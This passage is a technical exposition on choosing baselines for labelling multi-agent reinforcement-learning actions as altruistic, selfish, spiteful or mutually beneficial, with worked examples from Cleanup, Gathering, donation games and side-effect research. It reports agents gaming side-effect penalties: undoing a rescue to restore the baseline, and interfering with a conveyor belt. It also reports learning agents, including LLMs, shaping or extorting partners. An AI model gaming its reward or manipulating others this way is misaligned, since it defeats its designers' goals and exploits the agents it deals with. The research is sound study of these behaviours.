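$$\Delta_k(s,a) = Q_k(s,a) - \sum_{a'} b(a' \mid s)\, Q_k(s,a')$$

### A fixed default action

The simplest rule always picks the same action. Researchers who train teams of agents use this comparison to solve a different problem. When all the agents receive one shared reward, no agent can easily tell what its own action contributed. Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, describe the standard remedy, the difference reward:

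$$D^i = R(s, \mathbf{a}) - R(s, (\mathbf{a}^{-i}, c^i))$$

Here $R$ is the team's reward, $\mathbf{a}^{-i}$ is what the other agents did, and $c^i$ is a default action that replaces agent $i$'s own. Calculating the second term requires the full reward function or a simulator that can return to an earlier state.

To label actions, a researcher has to replace $R$ with each agent's own reward, because a shared reward allows only two labels. An action that raises it is mutually beneficial, and one that lowers it is spiteful. To include later effects, such as the extra apples that grow after cleaning, the researcher also has to replace immediate reward with return.

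Almost any default works for training, because the subtracted term doesn't depend on what agent $i$ did and so can't change which of the agent's actions scores highest. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* makes this point about a closely related measure, which stays aligned with the group's goal whatever default the designer picks. But the default can change how an action is labeled, as the mushroom example shows, so a default that has worked well in training may not be a good one for classifying actions.

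The main advantage of a fixed default is that it is the same for every agent, so researchers can compare agents with different habits. It fails in states where the default makes no sense, such as "eat red" when there are no red mushrooms nearby.

Replacing a single step may also be too small a change. Suppose an agent in Cleanup always works at the river until the water is clear. If the researcher makes it stand still for one step and then lets it follow its policy again, it will clean the same spot one step later. Each cleaning step would appear to have almost no effect, even if the whole trip produced 15 extra apples. To measure the trip's effect, the researcher has to replace all of it.

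### The agent's own average behaviour

Another option is to compare an action with what the agent usually does in the same situation. Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, trace this measure to the researchers David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, who called it aristocrat utility. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* explains the name as a loose reference to the comparison between an agent's actual action and its average one. The formula is

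$$\text{AU}^i = R(s, \mathbf{a}) - \sum_{b} \pi^i(b \mid s)\, R(s, (\mathbf{a}^{-i}, b))$$

This avoids having to choose a default, since the agent's policy supplies the alternatives. The training method Counterfactual Multiagent Policy Gradients (COMA) uses the same formula with expected return in place of immediate reward, so it includes later consequences while holding the other agents' current actions fixed. COMA estimates the expected returns with a neural network called a critic. Castellini and colleagues give several reasons why the critic is hard to train, including that it learns partly from its own earlier estimates, which keep changing, and that the number of joint actions it has to evaluate grows exponentially with the number of agents. If the critic's estimates are poor, labels based on them may be wrong.

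Holding the others' actions fixed is a problem when agents act one after another and can see what came before. Suppose one language model writes a plan and a second writes a program from it. The planner picks plan A or plan B equally often, and the program works 80% of the time after plan A and 40% after plan B. If a researcher swaps the plans but keeps the finished program, nothing changes and the planner gets no credit. Deshmukh and colleagues instead let the later agents respond:

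$$A_k = \mathbb{E}[R \mid a_1, \dots, a_k] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid a_1, \dots, a_{k-1}]$$

The first term is the team's expected reward after agent $k$ acts, and the second is its expected reward just before. Plan A gets a credit of $0.8 - 0.6 = 0.2$.

Their method, COSAC, estimates this credit without rerunning the task. It fits a formula that adds up a separate contribution from each agent's action, and samples what the later agents would have done after a different choice. In a test with 16 agents where the exact credits were known, its mean squared error was one-thirtieth that of a method that gives every agent the shared reward. The simple formula is biased when the effect of one agent's action depends on what the others do, much like the straight-line regressions that miss synergy between helpers. Adding terms for pairs of agents let COSAC handle a game in which the reward depended on the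 combination of actions.

The usual-behaviour baseline has a more basic drawback for labelling. The effects of an agent's actions, weighted by how often it takes them, always average to zero:

$$\sum_a \pi^i(a \mid s)\, \Delta_k(s,a) = 0$$

Under this baseline, an agent that always eats blue would never act altruistically and one that always eats red would never act selfishly, so the two would look the same. The label for an act can also change during training. While an agent eats only red, each red mushroom has no effect compared with its habit. If it later learns to eat blue 90% of the time, an occasional red mushroom leaves it 0.9 better off and the others 2.7 worse off, so eating red now counts as selfish. This baseline can show whether an act was unusually generous for a particular agent, but not whether the agent is generous.

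### The agent's absence

A researcher may want to know what the group would have earned if the agent had not been there at all. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls an early version of this measure wonderful life utility. If $z$ is the complete history of what happened and $G$ is the group's reward, it is

$$\text{WLU}^i = G(z) - G(\text{CL}_i(z))$$

The operation $\text{CL}_i$ replaces some parts of the history with a fixed value, such as zero. In one version, it replaces everything the agent affected. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) says the result is only "loosely" a world in which the agent never existed, because the calculation leaves everything else unchanged. Rerunning the game without the agent is more realistic, since the other agents can then behave differently.

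The classification of an idle player can depend on whether its behaviour is compared with standing still or with being absent from the game. Suppose four players in Externality Mushrooms each eat one green mushroom while the fifth does nothing. The four mushrooms give a total reward of 8, so each of the five players gets 1.6. If the fifth player were absent and the game divided the same reward among the other four, each would get 2. Compared with its absence, the idle player gains 1.6 and reduces the others' total reward by 1.6, which is selfish, but it has no effect compared with standing still.

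Comparing an agent's presence with its absence suits questions about the whole agent, such as whether the others are better off for having it around. *Melting Pot 2.0* suggests a similar test, which measures whether the average return of a background population falls when trained agents join it. The effect on the agent itself is harder to interpret, because an agent that isn't in the game has no return. Setting its return to zero only shows whether the agent earns anything by taking part.

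The baseline also undervalues agents that can replace each other. If two agents are cleaning the river and either could do all the work, removing one changes little, so neither appears to help much. Some estimates from recorded behaviour deal with this by averaging an agent's contribution over groups of different sizes, as the Shapley value does.

### The best selfish alternative

To find out what an agent gave up, a researcher can compare its action with the one that would have earned it the most. The cost is then

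$$c = \max_{a'} Q_i(s,a') - Q_i(s,a)$$

If an action is compared with the one that is best for the actor, its cost to the actor can never be negative, so the actor can never gain. No action can then be classified as mutually beneficial or selfish, and any action that helps others is either altruistic or has no cost to the actor. The selfishly best action counts as having no effect on anyone, however much it helps or harms people compared with doing nothing.

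In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) trained agents whose whole policies can be compared this way. In one experiment, two agents each had to collect wood, a hammer and the only key to a factory, make a box and leave. The first agent learned from its own reward plus the second agent's reward multiplied by a weight, which the researchers call a caring coefficient. The second agent followed fixed rules. Most of the rewards are negative because each step subtracted 1, and the second agent lost 100 if it never got the key.

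| Weight on the second agent's reward | What the first agent did | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 1/90 | Left with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | Returned the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Let the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

Compared with the selfish policy in the first row, returning the key cost the first agent 1 and gave the second agent 90, while letting the second agent go first cost 9 and gave 98. Compared with returning the key, letting the second agent go first cost 8 and gave 8. This makes it altruistic under both baselines, but its benefit is about 11 times its cost under the selfish baseline and equal to its cost under the other.

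The weights at which the first agent changed its behaviour follow from these numbers. It returns the key once the weight times 90 exceeds 1, and it waits once the weight times 8 exceeds 8. These conditions have the same form as Hamilton's rule, with the weight in place of relatedness.

The selfish baseline is only as accurate as the researcher's estimate of the best selfish behaviour. If training stopped before the selfish agent found its best policy, a helpful policy may appear to earn the actor more than the selfish one. The available options also change from state to state. When no red mushroom is in reach, eating a green one is the best selfish choice, so the actor gives up nothing by eating it.

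### The starting state and inaction

Researchers who study side effects have tested other baselines in detail. They want agents to do a task without needlessly disrupting their surroundings, so they penalize an agent according to how far the current state is from a baseline state. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) compare three baseline states.

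| Baseline | State used for comparison at step $t$ |
| --- | --- |
| Starting state | $s_0$, the state in which the agent began |
| Permanent inaction | $s_t^{(0)}$, the state if the agent had done nothing since the start |
| Stepwise inaction | $s_t^{(t-1)}$, the state if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action |

Krakovna and colleagues' penalties measure changes to the world, such as which states the agent can still reach. To classify actions, a researcher would instead compare the returns each agent could expect from the two states, and add any rewards already collected. The problems that Krakovna and colleagues found also apply to this comparison.

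Comparing the outcome with the starting state counts changes the agent didn't cause as its effects. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test environments, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person, and the agent only has to walk to a goal. An agent that loses reward for any difference from the start has a reason to take the sushi off the belt so the person can't eat it. This behavior, which they call interference, appeared when they combined the starting-state baseline with either of two penalties based on what the agent could still achieve, but not when they used the inaction baselines. In Cleanup, waste builds up even if no one acts. An agent that slowed the build-up would look harmful because the water would still be dirtier than at the start.

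Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also measured harm to others against the starting state. In one version of their reward, the agent that acts first loses reward if it leaves others with lower expected returns than they had at the start, but gains nothing by raising them. In their example, several other agents will later want to play with a doll. If the first agent is rewarded for the others' average return, it moves the doll closer to most of them. With the harm-only reward, it leaves the doll in place, because moving it would make one of the others walk further. The starting state works as a baseline here because the other agents don't act until the first one has finished.

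Comparing the action with permanent inaction avoids blaming the agent for changes that would have happened anyway, but it can lead the agent to undo its own useful work, a problem called offsetting. In another test, a vase breaks if it reaches the end of a conveyor belt, and the agent gets a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the rescued vase counts as a departure from the baseline. With several of the penalties, the agent learned to collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

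When costs and benefits are added together, a benefit can hide a harm. Suppose an agent saves the others 10 apples early in a game and destroys 6 of their apples later. The others still have 4 more apples than if the agent had done nothing throughout the game, so its behaviour as a whole helped them. This total is a fair summary of the game, but it doesn't show the later attack.

Stepwise inaction would record the two acts separately, as a gain of 10 and a loss of 6. To include delayed effects, Krakovna and colleagues compare what happens if the agent acts and then does nothing with what happens if it skips the action and does nothing from then on. This removed offsetting in the vase test, but it ignores anything the agent will do next. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses an agent that opens the front door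 to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. Stepwise inaction counts opening the door as breaking the vase, even if the agent always closes the door behind it. Opening the door does no damage if the comparison assumes that the agent then follows its usual policy instead of doing nothing. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) considers a compromise that evaluates a plan over a fixed number of steps. Opening and closing the door would then count as one action, although the agent could again offset its effects within that period.

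A penalty for side effects can also discourage help, because a rescue changes the world too. In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that could free a person from a vat by smashing it. In one layout, the vat stood on the agent's shortest route to its goal. With only its task reward, the agent freed the person in 98.7% of the final training episodes. With a side-effect penalty added, it did so in 0.3%. In another layout, the rescue required a detour, which the agent never made with the task reward alone. When a term for the person's welfare was added to the task reward and the penalty, the rescue rate was 99.8% in both layouts. The rescues made with the task reward alone were probably mutually beneficial, since the vat was in the agent's way. Measuring the effects on each agent separately can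 distinguish such rescues from altruistic ones, but a penalty on the size of a change can't.

### Harm and failure to benefit

Measuring only an action's net effect on a recipient may miss cases in which the action made the recipient worse off. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both raise the survival rate from 50% to 80%, but Treatment 2 kills some people who would have recovered without it.

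In the notation used for rewards, let $G_j^a$ be recipient $j$'s return after the action and $G_j^0$ its return after the baseline, with the same luck in both cases. The expected harm and the expected gross benefit are

$$h_j = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\; G_j^0 - G_j^a)\right], \qquad g_j = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\; G_j^a - G_j^0)\right]$$

The difference $g_j - h_j$ is the net effect $\Delta_j$. Treatment 1 saves 30% of patients and harms none. Treatment 2 saves 40% but kills 10% who would otherwise have lived, so both treatments have a net effect of 30%.

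Average outcomes can't separate the two quantities, because no patient is both treated and untreated. The calculation needs a causal model that predicts what would have happened to the same patient if the treatment decision had been different. A simulator can serve as that model if matching events in the two runs use the same random numbers. The distinction can matter a lot in practice. Using a model of a real drug, Richens and colleagues found that a lower dose could reduce expected harm by 90% while reducing the treatment's effect by only 2%.

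Under their formula, whether someone has caused harm or merely failed to help depends on the default chosen for comparison. If Alice doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs, she has done him no harm compared with the default of not giving him any. If she works in a shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the natural default is handing them over, so keeping them harms him. Similarly, an agent that eats red instead of blue has failed to give the other players 3. If the players had agreed to take turns eating blue and it was this agent's turn, eating blue would be a reasonable default and eating red would count as harm. Richens and colleagues treat the default as part of the question of whether an action causes harm, and offer no general method for choosing it.

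A rival definition by Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern uses a default level of welfare instead of a default action. As Richens and colleagues describe it, an action harms someone if it leaves them below that level and a different action would have left them better off. If the default level for each player in Externality Mushrooms were 0.5, eating a red mushroom would harm the other four players, because they get nothing from it and would have got 0.75 each from a blue one. Richens and colleagues object that this definition can blame people who only failed to help. A stated default action has another advantage for classifying actions, because comparing an action with it gives both the actor's cost and the recipient's benefit.

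Even with a default action, the classification can depend on how other agents would react. In another of their examples, Alice steals 1 dollar from Bob and thereby prevents Eve from stealing 2. Bob ends up 1 dollar better off than if Alice had done nothing, so the theft appears mutually beneficial. If the calculation keeps Eve's actual behaviour fixed, so that she steals nothing in either case, Bob is 1 dollar worse off and the theft is selfish.

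### When doing nothing is harmful or impossible

Inaction is a poor baseline for an agent that is already controlling something. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which crashes if the driving agent does nothing. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car would count as harmless, and nearly every second of ordinary driving would count as rescuing the passengers. Continuing to follow the road would be a better baseline, but choosing it requires knowing what the agent is supposed to do. Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could design a safe default policy for such tasks, although this takes time and isn't always feasible.

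A language model that must answer has no obvious way to do nothing. Naiff and Goel suggest treating an output such as an empty string as inaction, but in a conversation or a game, an empty reply has consequences of its own. Suppose a model has to divide 10 points between itself and another player, and both get nothing if it gives no valid answer. If it keeps 6 and gives away 4, both players get more than they would have from an empty reply.

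| Baseline | Effect on the model | Effect on the other player | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An empty reply | +6 | +4 | Mutual benefit |
| Keeping everything | −4 | +4 | Altruism |
| An equal split | +1 | −1 | Selfishness |
| The model's own average, if it usually keeps 7 | −1 | +1 | Altruism |

Comparing the action with an empty reply is the least informative of these options, because any division that leaves both players with something then looks mutually beneficial. The model's own average is easy to estimate by giving it the same prompt many times, but comparing the action with that average can't show whether the model is generous in general. Comparing the action with keeping everything shows how much the model gave up. Comparing it with an equal split shows whether the model met a particular standard of fairness, which researchers have to justify.

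Removing a language model from a group is also hard to define. Deshmukh and colleagues describe a method for a pair of models, one that reasons about a problem and one that solves it. The method "removes" the first model by giving the second an empty prompt. They point out that such shortcuts don't generally extend to longer chains of models. A study could replace the missing model with a weaker one or a fixed message, but it would then measure the difference between the original and that replacement.

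### Choosing a baseline

The right baseline depends on what the study wants to know.

| Question | Suitable baseline |
| --- | --- |
| Did the agent help or harm others by getting involved? | Doing nothing, if that is possible and safe |
| What did the agent give up by helping? | The best selfish alternative |
| Was the action unusually generous for this agent? | The agent's own average behaviour |
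| Are the others better off with the agent in the group? | The agent's absence |
| Did the agent do less than others were entitled to expect? | The agreed or required behaviour |

For agents that learn only from their own reward, the most useful baseline for checking cost is the best selfish alternative, meaning the available action that would have earned the agent the most reward. No other baseline made up of actions the agent could have taken gives a higher cost, so an action that costs nothing by this measure isn't altruistic under any of them. A positive cost is no evidence that the agent values others' welfare, because the agent may have failed to learn an option that earns more reward.

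A study can also test whether an action's label stays the same when the baseline changes. If the action's effects on the actor and on others have the same signs compared with every available alternative, they will have those signs compared with any mixture of the alternatives, because the effect compared with a mixture is an average of the separate effects. Judged by immediate rewards, eating a green mushroom is mutually beneficial compared with doing nothing, altruistic compared with eating red and selfish compared with eating blue, so its label depends on the baseline. Eating blue gives the others more than any alternative does, so it counts as helping under every such baseline, but whether the eater loses anything depends on the comparison.

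## Immediate effects, lifetime effects and the responses of others

Each round, two agents simultaneously decide whether to help each other. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3. Both agents help until either one refuses, and never help again after that. This is a version of the repeated donation game, which *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* describes as the most basic model of reciprocity. Refusing is the baseline for measuring the effects of helping.

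In the round itself, helping leaves an agent 1 worse off than refusing would, and leaves its partner 3 better off. The immediate effect, written with the actor first, is $(-1, +3)$, which is altruism.

The lifetime effect also counts later rounds. Suppose each round's reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. If both agents keep helping, each earns $3 - 1 = 2$ per round, and its return is

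$$2 + 2(0.9) + 2(0.9)^2 + \dots = \frac{2}{1 - 0.9} = 20$$

An agent that refuses gets 3 in that round, because its partner has already decided to help, but gets nothing afterwards. Helping therefore raises the actor's return from 3 to 20, a gain of 17, and the partner's from $-1$ to 20, a gain of 21. The lifetime effect is $(+17, +21)$, so the same act is now mutually beneficial.

With a cost $c$, a benefit $b$ and a discount factor $\gamma$, the lifetime effect on the actor is

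$$\frac{b - c}{1 - \gamma} - b = \frac{\gamma b - c}{1 - \gamma}$$

This is positive when $\gamma b > c$, which has the same form as Hamilton's rule with the discount factor in place of relatedness. In the example, the label switches at $\gamma = 1/3$. Below that, helping is altruistic even though the partner would repay it, because the discounted repayment is worth less than the cost of helping.

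### Holding actions or policies fixed

The gain of 17 exists only because the partner reacts. Suppose a researcher has a recording of a game in which both agents always helped, and wants to know what would have happened if one had refused in the first round. If the researcher changes only that action in the recording, the partner still helps in every round. The refusal raises the actor's payoff by 1 and lowers the partner's by 3, so the effect of helping is $(-1, +3)$ however many rounds the researcher counts. If the researcher changes all of the actor's actions to refusals and still keeps the partner's as recorded, the effect of helping throughout is $(-10, +30)$, which is also altruism.

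If the researcher keeps the partner's policy instead, the partner stops helping after the refusal, and the effect of helping is $(+17, +21)$. The actor's 17 combines an immediate loss of 1 with a gain of 18 that depends on how both agents behave later. Formal methods can split an effect this way, which is most useful with recorded behaviour. But to find out whether the actor lost by helping, a researcher has to include the partner's reaction, because the partner would have reacted to a refusal.

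The actor's own later behaviour matters too. If it refused once and then resumed helping a partner that never helped again, its return would be $3 - 9 = -6$. Helping in the first round is worth 26 compared with that.

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, measured how much the other player's policy matters in a game called Coins. Two players, each with its own colour, move around a small grid. Picking up any coin earns 1 point, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained one policy to maximise the players' combined score and another to maximise only its own. They also built an agent that switches between the two. It cooperates until its partner has gained too much from uncooperative moves, plays selfishly for long enough that the partner loses more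 than it gained, then cooperates again.

Against a player that always cooperated, an agent scored 41 points less by cooperating throughout than by playing selfishly. Its cooperation raised the other player's score from −56 to 68, so the policy was altruistic. Against the retaliating agent, the same policy scored 33 points more than playing selfishly, so it was mutually beneficial.

The retaliating agent also has to estimate how much its partner gains from each uncooperative move. It compares simulations of that move with simulations of the cooperative one, assuming that both players cooperate afterwards. The estimate deliberately leaves out the retaliation, because its purpose is to measure how tempting the move was. The same calculation would be wrong for labelling the move, because retaliation can change the label. Taking the other player's coin is selfish in its immediate effects, but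 if the victim retaliates and both players end up with lower scores, it is spiteful over the whole game.

### Why biologists count the whole lifetime

Biologists insist on measuring lifetime effects because altruism and mutual benefit need different explanations. A helpful act that raises the actor's own lifetime reproduction can spread for that reason alone. One that lowers it can spread only if the help goes to individuals likely to carry the same genes, such as relatives. Reciprocity between unrelated individuals counts as mutual benefit because it raises the actor's own lifetime reproduction.

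West and colleagues note that Hamilton thought reciprocal altruism was misnamed. They suspect the name contributes to the common mistake of treating kin selection and reciprocity as the two leading explanations of altruism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* lists vampire bats among its examples of altruism, since they regurgitate blood for group members that failed to feed that night. But under the lifetime rule, the donation is mutually beneficial if the recipient later feeds the donor and that meal is worth more to the donor than the one it gave up.

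Immediate effects still need names. *Distinguishing four fundamental approaches to the evolution of helping* (Bshary and Bergmüller, 2008) puts them in a separate table so that readers don't confuse them with lifetime effects.

| | Recipient gains now | Recipient loses now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Actor gains now** | Self-serving mutually beneficial behaviour | Cheating |
| **Actor loses now** | Investing | Punishing |

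Their reason is that animals change their behaviour in response to what they have just experienced, so a theory of how individuals behave has to include immediate payoffs. The same is true of learning agents. An immediate cost of 1 is a loss that an agent has to accept before it can discover that helping benefits it later, and it shows where a partner might be tempted to cheat. It is also the amount the actor is risking, since an investment that nobody repays turns out to be altruistic.

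Whether investing benefits the actor on average depends on its partners. Suppose some partners follow the rule in the helping game and the rest never help. An actor that helps in the first round gains 17 if its partner reciprocates and loses 1 if its partner doesn't. If a share $p$ of partners reciprocate, the average effect on the actor is $18p - 1$, so helping in the first round is mutually beneficial on average if more than one partner in 18 reciprocates.

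Bshary and Bergmüller define both immediate and lifetime effects with the recipient's behaviour held constant. For lifetime effects, this presumably means holding its strategy constant, because if its actions were constant, no investment could bring a return. Bshary and Bergmüller also distinguish the effect of one individual's behaviour from the outcome of an interaction. When both agents help in the same round, each earns 2 as the outcome of both acts, but each agent's own help lowers its reward for that round by 1.

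### From one step to one episode

A researcher studying artificial agents can count an action's effects over one step, one episode or the whole of training. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes a game called Gathering that illustrates the difference between a step and an episode. Two agents collect apples, which each give a reward of 1 and grow back after a delay. Either agent can also fire a beam, and an agent hit twice is removed from the game for a set number of steps. Hitting the other agent earns no reward.

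Suppose an agent fails to collect 1 apple because it is attacking its rival. While the rival is away, the attacker gets 3 apples it would otherwise have lost to the rival, and the rival fails to collect 4. If the researcher stops counting when the attack ends, the attacker has lost 1 apple and the rival has lost nothing. Over the whole episode, the attacker gains 2 apples and the rival loses 4, so the effect is $(+2, -4)$ and the attack is selfish.

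Discounting can also change this label. If the 3 extra apples arrive 20 steps after the loss, they are worth about 2.5 apples with $\gamma = 0.99$, and the attack is still selfish. With $\gamma = 0.9$ they are worth about 0.4, so the attacker loses too and the attack is spiteful. The label changes at a $\gamma$ of about 0.947. Leibo and colleagues found that agents attacked more readily when they discounted the future less. They thought this was probably because the reward for attacking comes late.

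The number of apples matters too. When apples grow back faster than one agent can pick them, an agent gains nothing by removing its rival. An attack is then spiteful because it wastes the attacker's time and harms the rival. Even agents with high discount factors didn't learn to attack under those conditions. But an agent that never attacks may not have learned how. Agents with larger neural networks attacked more, which Leibo and colleagues attributed to the difficulty of aiming at a moving rival.

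They also argue that cooperation and defection are properties of policies, which would make it a mistake to label single actions. Gathering partly supports this. Removing a rival takes two hits, so if a researcher deletes either hit and keeps every other recorded action, the rival stays in the game. Each hit then gets credit for the whole effect, and adding the two credits counts that effect twice. If the researcher instead deletes a hit and lets the attacker's policy continue from there, each hit appears to do almost nothing, as single cleaning steps do in Cleanup. Treating the whole attack as one action avoids both problems.

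Leibo and colleagues compared whole policies by pairing aggressive agents with peaceful ones. Most of the settings that produced a social dilemma produced a prisoner's dilemma, where an aggressive policy earns more than a peaceful one whatever the rival does, and always leaves the rival worse off. Aggression is therefore selfish over an episode in which the rival's policy is fixed. But two aggressive agents earn less than two peaceful ones. If one agent's attacks taught a peaceful rival to attack too, both could end up worse off, and the aggression would be spiteful over all of training.

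### Effects on what others learn

Suppose each episode consists of one exchange. A learner decides whether to help a second agent, which then decides whether to repay it. Helping and repaying each cost the agent that does it 1 and give the other agent 3. The learner starts by helping half the time. Helping brings it a net gain of 2 if the second agent always repays and a net loss of 1 if the second agent never does. After each episode, the learner changes its probability of helping by 0.1 times this gain or loss.

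| Episode | Learner's chance of helping (with repayment / without) | Second agent's expected reward (with / without) | Effect of repaying on the second agent | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 1.0 / 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.7 / 0.4 | 1.4 / 1.2 | +0.2 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 0.9 / 0.3 | 1.8 / 0.9 | +0.9 | +0.6 |

Repaying benefits the learner in every episode. It is altruistic if the researcher counts one or two episodes and mutually beneficial if the researcher counts three. The second agent cannot gain from repaying within the same episode, because the game ends after it repays, so its return comes entirely from what the learner learns.

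Training an agent to take such effects into account is called opponent shaping, even when the other agent isn't an opponent. An early method is LOLA, from Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. Let $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ be the parameters of two agents' policies and $V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2)$ the first agent's expected return. An independent learner tries to raise $V^1$ with the other agent's parameters as they are. A LOLA agent tries to raise its return after the other agent's next learning step, $\Delta\theta^2$:

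$$V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2 + \Delta\theta^2) \approx V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2) + (\Delta\theta^2)^{T}\, \nabla_{\theta^2} V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2)$$

The last term multiplies the change in the other agent's policy by what that change is worth to the first agent. Since $\Delta\theta^2$ depends on how the first agent plays, the first agent can influence it. In the example above, looking one learning step ahead is enough to make repaying the better choice, because 1.4 is more than 1.2. Foerster and colleagues tested the method on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, of which the helping game is one version. Independent learners mostly learned to defect, while pairs of LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move.

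LOLA looks only one learning step ahead, whereas Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, count rewards over many episodes. A learner usually updates its policy from a batch of games played in parallel. In a batch of 100, an action in one game has about a hundredth of the influence on the update that it would have if that game were played alone, but the update changes the learner's play in all 100 games. Their method therefore credits an action with later rewards from its own game until the episode ends, and then with rewards from every game in the batch. A researcher who followed only the game in which the action happened would miss most of its effect on learning.

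Shaping can harm or help the learner. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, paired two copies of a small language model for trials of five episodes, each with 20 rounds. One copy learned after every episode. The other, the shaper, learned only after the whole trial, from its total reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper steered the learner towards behaviour it could exploit, whereas two ordinary learners settled on mutual defection. In the stag hunt, where both players do best by cooperating but cooperating alone is risky, the shaper steered the pair towards mutual cooperation. Judged by its effects over the whole trial, the shaper's behaviour was selfish in the prisoner's dilemma and mutually beneficial in the stag hunt.

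An agent can influence what another agent learns without planning to. In the game Coins, Lerer and Peysakhovich paired their retaliating agent, whose policy was fixed, with a new agent that learned only from its own reward. The new agent learned to cooperate, and each earned more than selfish players do when paired together. When the partner always cooperated instead, the new agent learned to exploit it. Unconditional help can therefore reduce the helper's reward more over all of training than in any one episode.

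Agents can also try to influence each other's learning by giving each other rewards, as in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020). If the reward comes out of the giver's own, giving it is altruistic at that step. It becomes mutually beneficial if it teaches the recipient to do something worth more to the giver than the reward given. But if the reward counts only in the recipient's training reward, it doesn't increase the recipient's task reward, and any benefit has to come later.

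The line between an episode and training is less clear for agents that adapt as they play. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents whose behaviour depends on everything that has happened so far in the episode. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against simple players with randomly chosen fixed strategies. The agents had to work out from their partner's moves how best to respond, so they in effect learned within the episode, without changing their networks' parameters. This let other agents shape their behaviour. A new agent trained against a frozen copy of one of these agents learned to extort it, drawing it into cooperation on unfair terms. When two extorting agents trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both ended up cooperating.

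Agents trained only against another learner ended up defecting, as did agents that were told at the start whom they were playing. When the partner is an agent of this kind, a measurement that holds its policy fixed already includes some learning, but not the changes to the network's parameters between episodes. To include those changes, a researcher has to save the agents partway through training and train them twice from that point, once with the action and once without.

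### Punishment

Punishment initially lowers the rewards of both the punisher and the target. Bshary and Bergmüller note that the biologists Tim Clutton-Brock and Geoffrey Parker called it "temporarily spiteful". Its classification over a lifetime depends on how the target responds. West and colleagues object to phrases such as "altruistic punishment" unless someone has analysed the particular case, because punishment can be selfish, altruistic or spiteful.

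For example, suppose that in the helping game an agent gives up 1 to take 4 from another, later rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per round, and any change in behaviour starts in the next round and lasts.

| What the punishment changes | Effect on the punisher | Effect on the target | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | −1 | −4 | Spite |
| The target had been accepting the punisher's help without returning it, and now returns it | +26 | −13 | Selfishness |
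| The two had stopped helping each other, and now start again | +17 | +14 | Mutual benefit |
| The two never meet again, but the target now helps its next partner, which helps only those that help it | −1 | +14 | Altruism |

In the second row, for example, the punisher goes from losing 1 per round to earning 2. This gain of 3 per round is worth 27 after discounting, or 26 after subtracting the 1 it lost by punishing. The target's income falls from 3 to 2 per round, a discounted loss of 9. Together with its immediate loss of 4, it loses 13.

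The target's next partner is also a recipient, gaining 18 in the last row without having been involved in the punishment. An experiment that records only the punishers' and targets' losses will always classify punishment as spiteful, whether the punishers are trained agents or language models.

### When a lifetime has no obvious length

Researchers often have to choose what counts as an artificial agent's lifetime, whereas an animal's ends when it dies. The discount factor is part of that choice. In the repeated game, helping would lower the discounted return of an agent trained with $\gamma = 0.2$ by 0.5, but would raise its total undiscounted reward over ten rounds by 17. The discounted figure helps explain why the agent refuses to help, and the undiscounted figure shows how much reward it loses by refusing. If the two figures give different labels, a study should report both.

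The chance that a game will end after any round has the same effect as discounting. If the helping game continues after each round with probability $w$, the next round's reward counts $w\gamma$ times as much as this round's, and helping is mutually beneficial when $w\gamma > 1/3$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, helping is mutually beneficial if $w = 0.5$ but not if $w = 0.3$.

A known last round causes a different problem. Without discounting, helping for the last $n$ rounds returns $2n$ and refusing returns 3, so helping is mutually beneficial until the final round and altruistic in it. If the partner will refuse in the final round regardless, helping in the round before is also altruistic, and the same reasoning can apply to every earlier round. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained their agents on games of Coins that could end at any step and lasted 500 steps on average. Weis and colleagues used exactly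 100 rounds, which they considered long enough for their small networks to behave as if the game had no end.

Stopping the measurement early is different from the game ending early, because the agents still get the later rewards that the measurement misses. In the helping game with $\gamma = 0.9$, one further round is enough to show that helping benefits the actor, who is 0.8 ahead by then. But measuring 90% of the later gain takes 22 further rounds. Lerer and Peysakhovich note that short simulations are enough if an action can affect rewards only for a limited number of steps.

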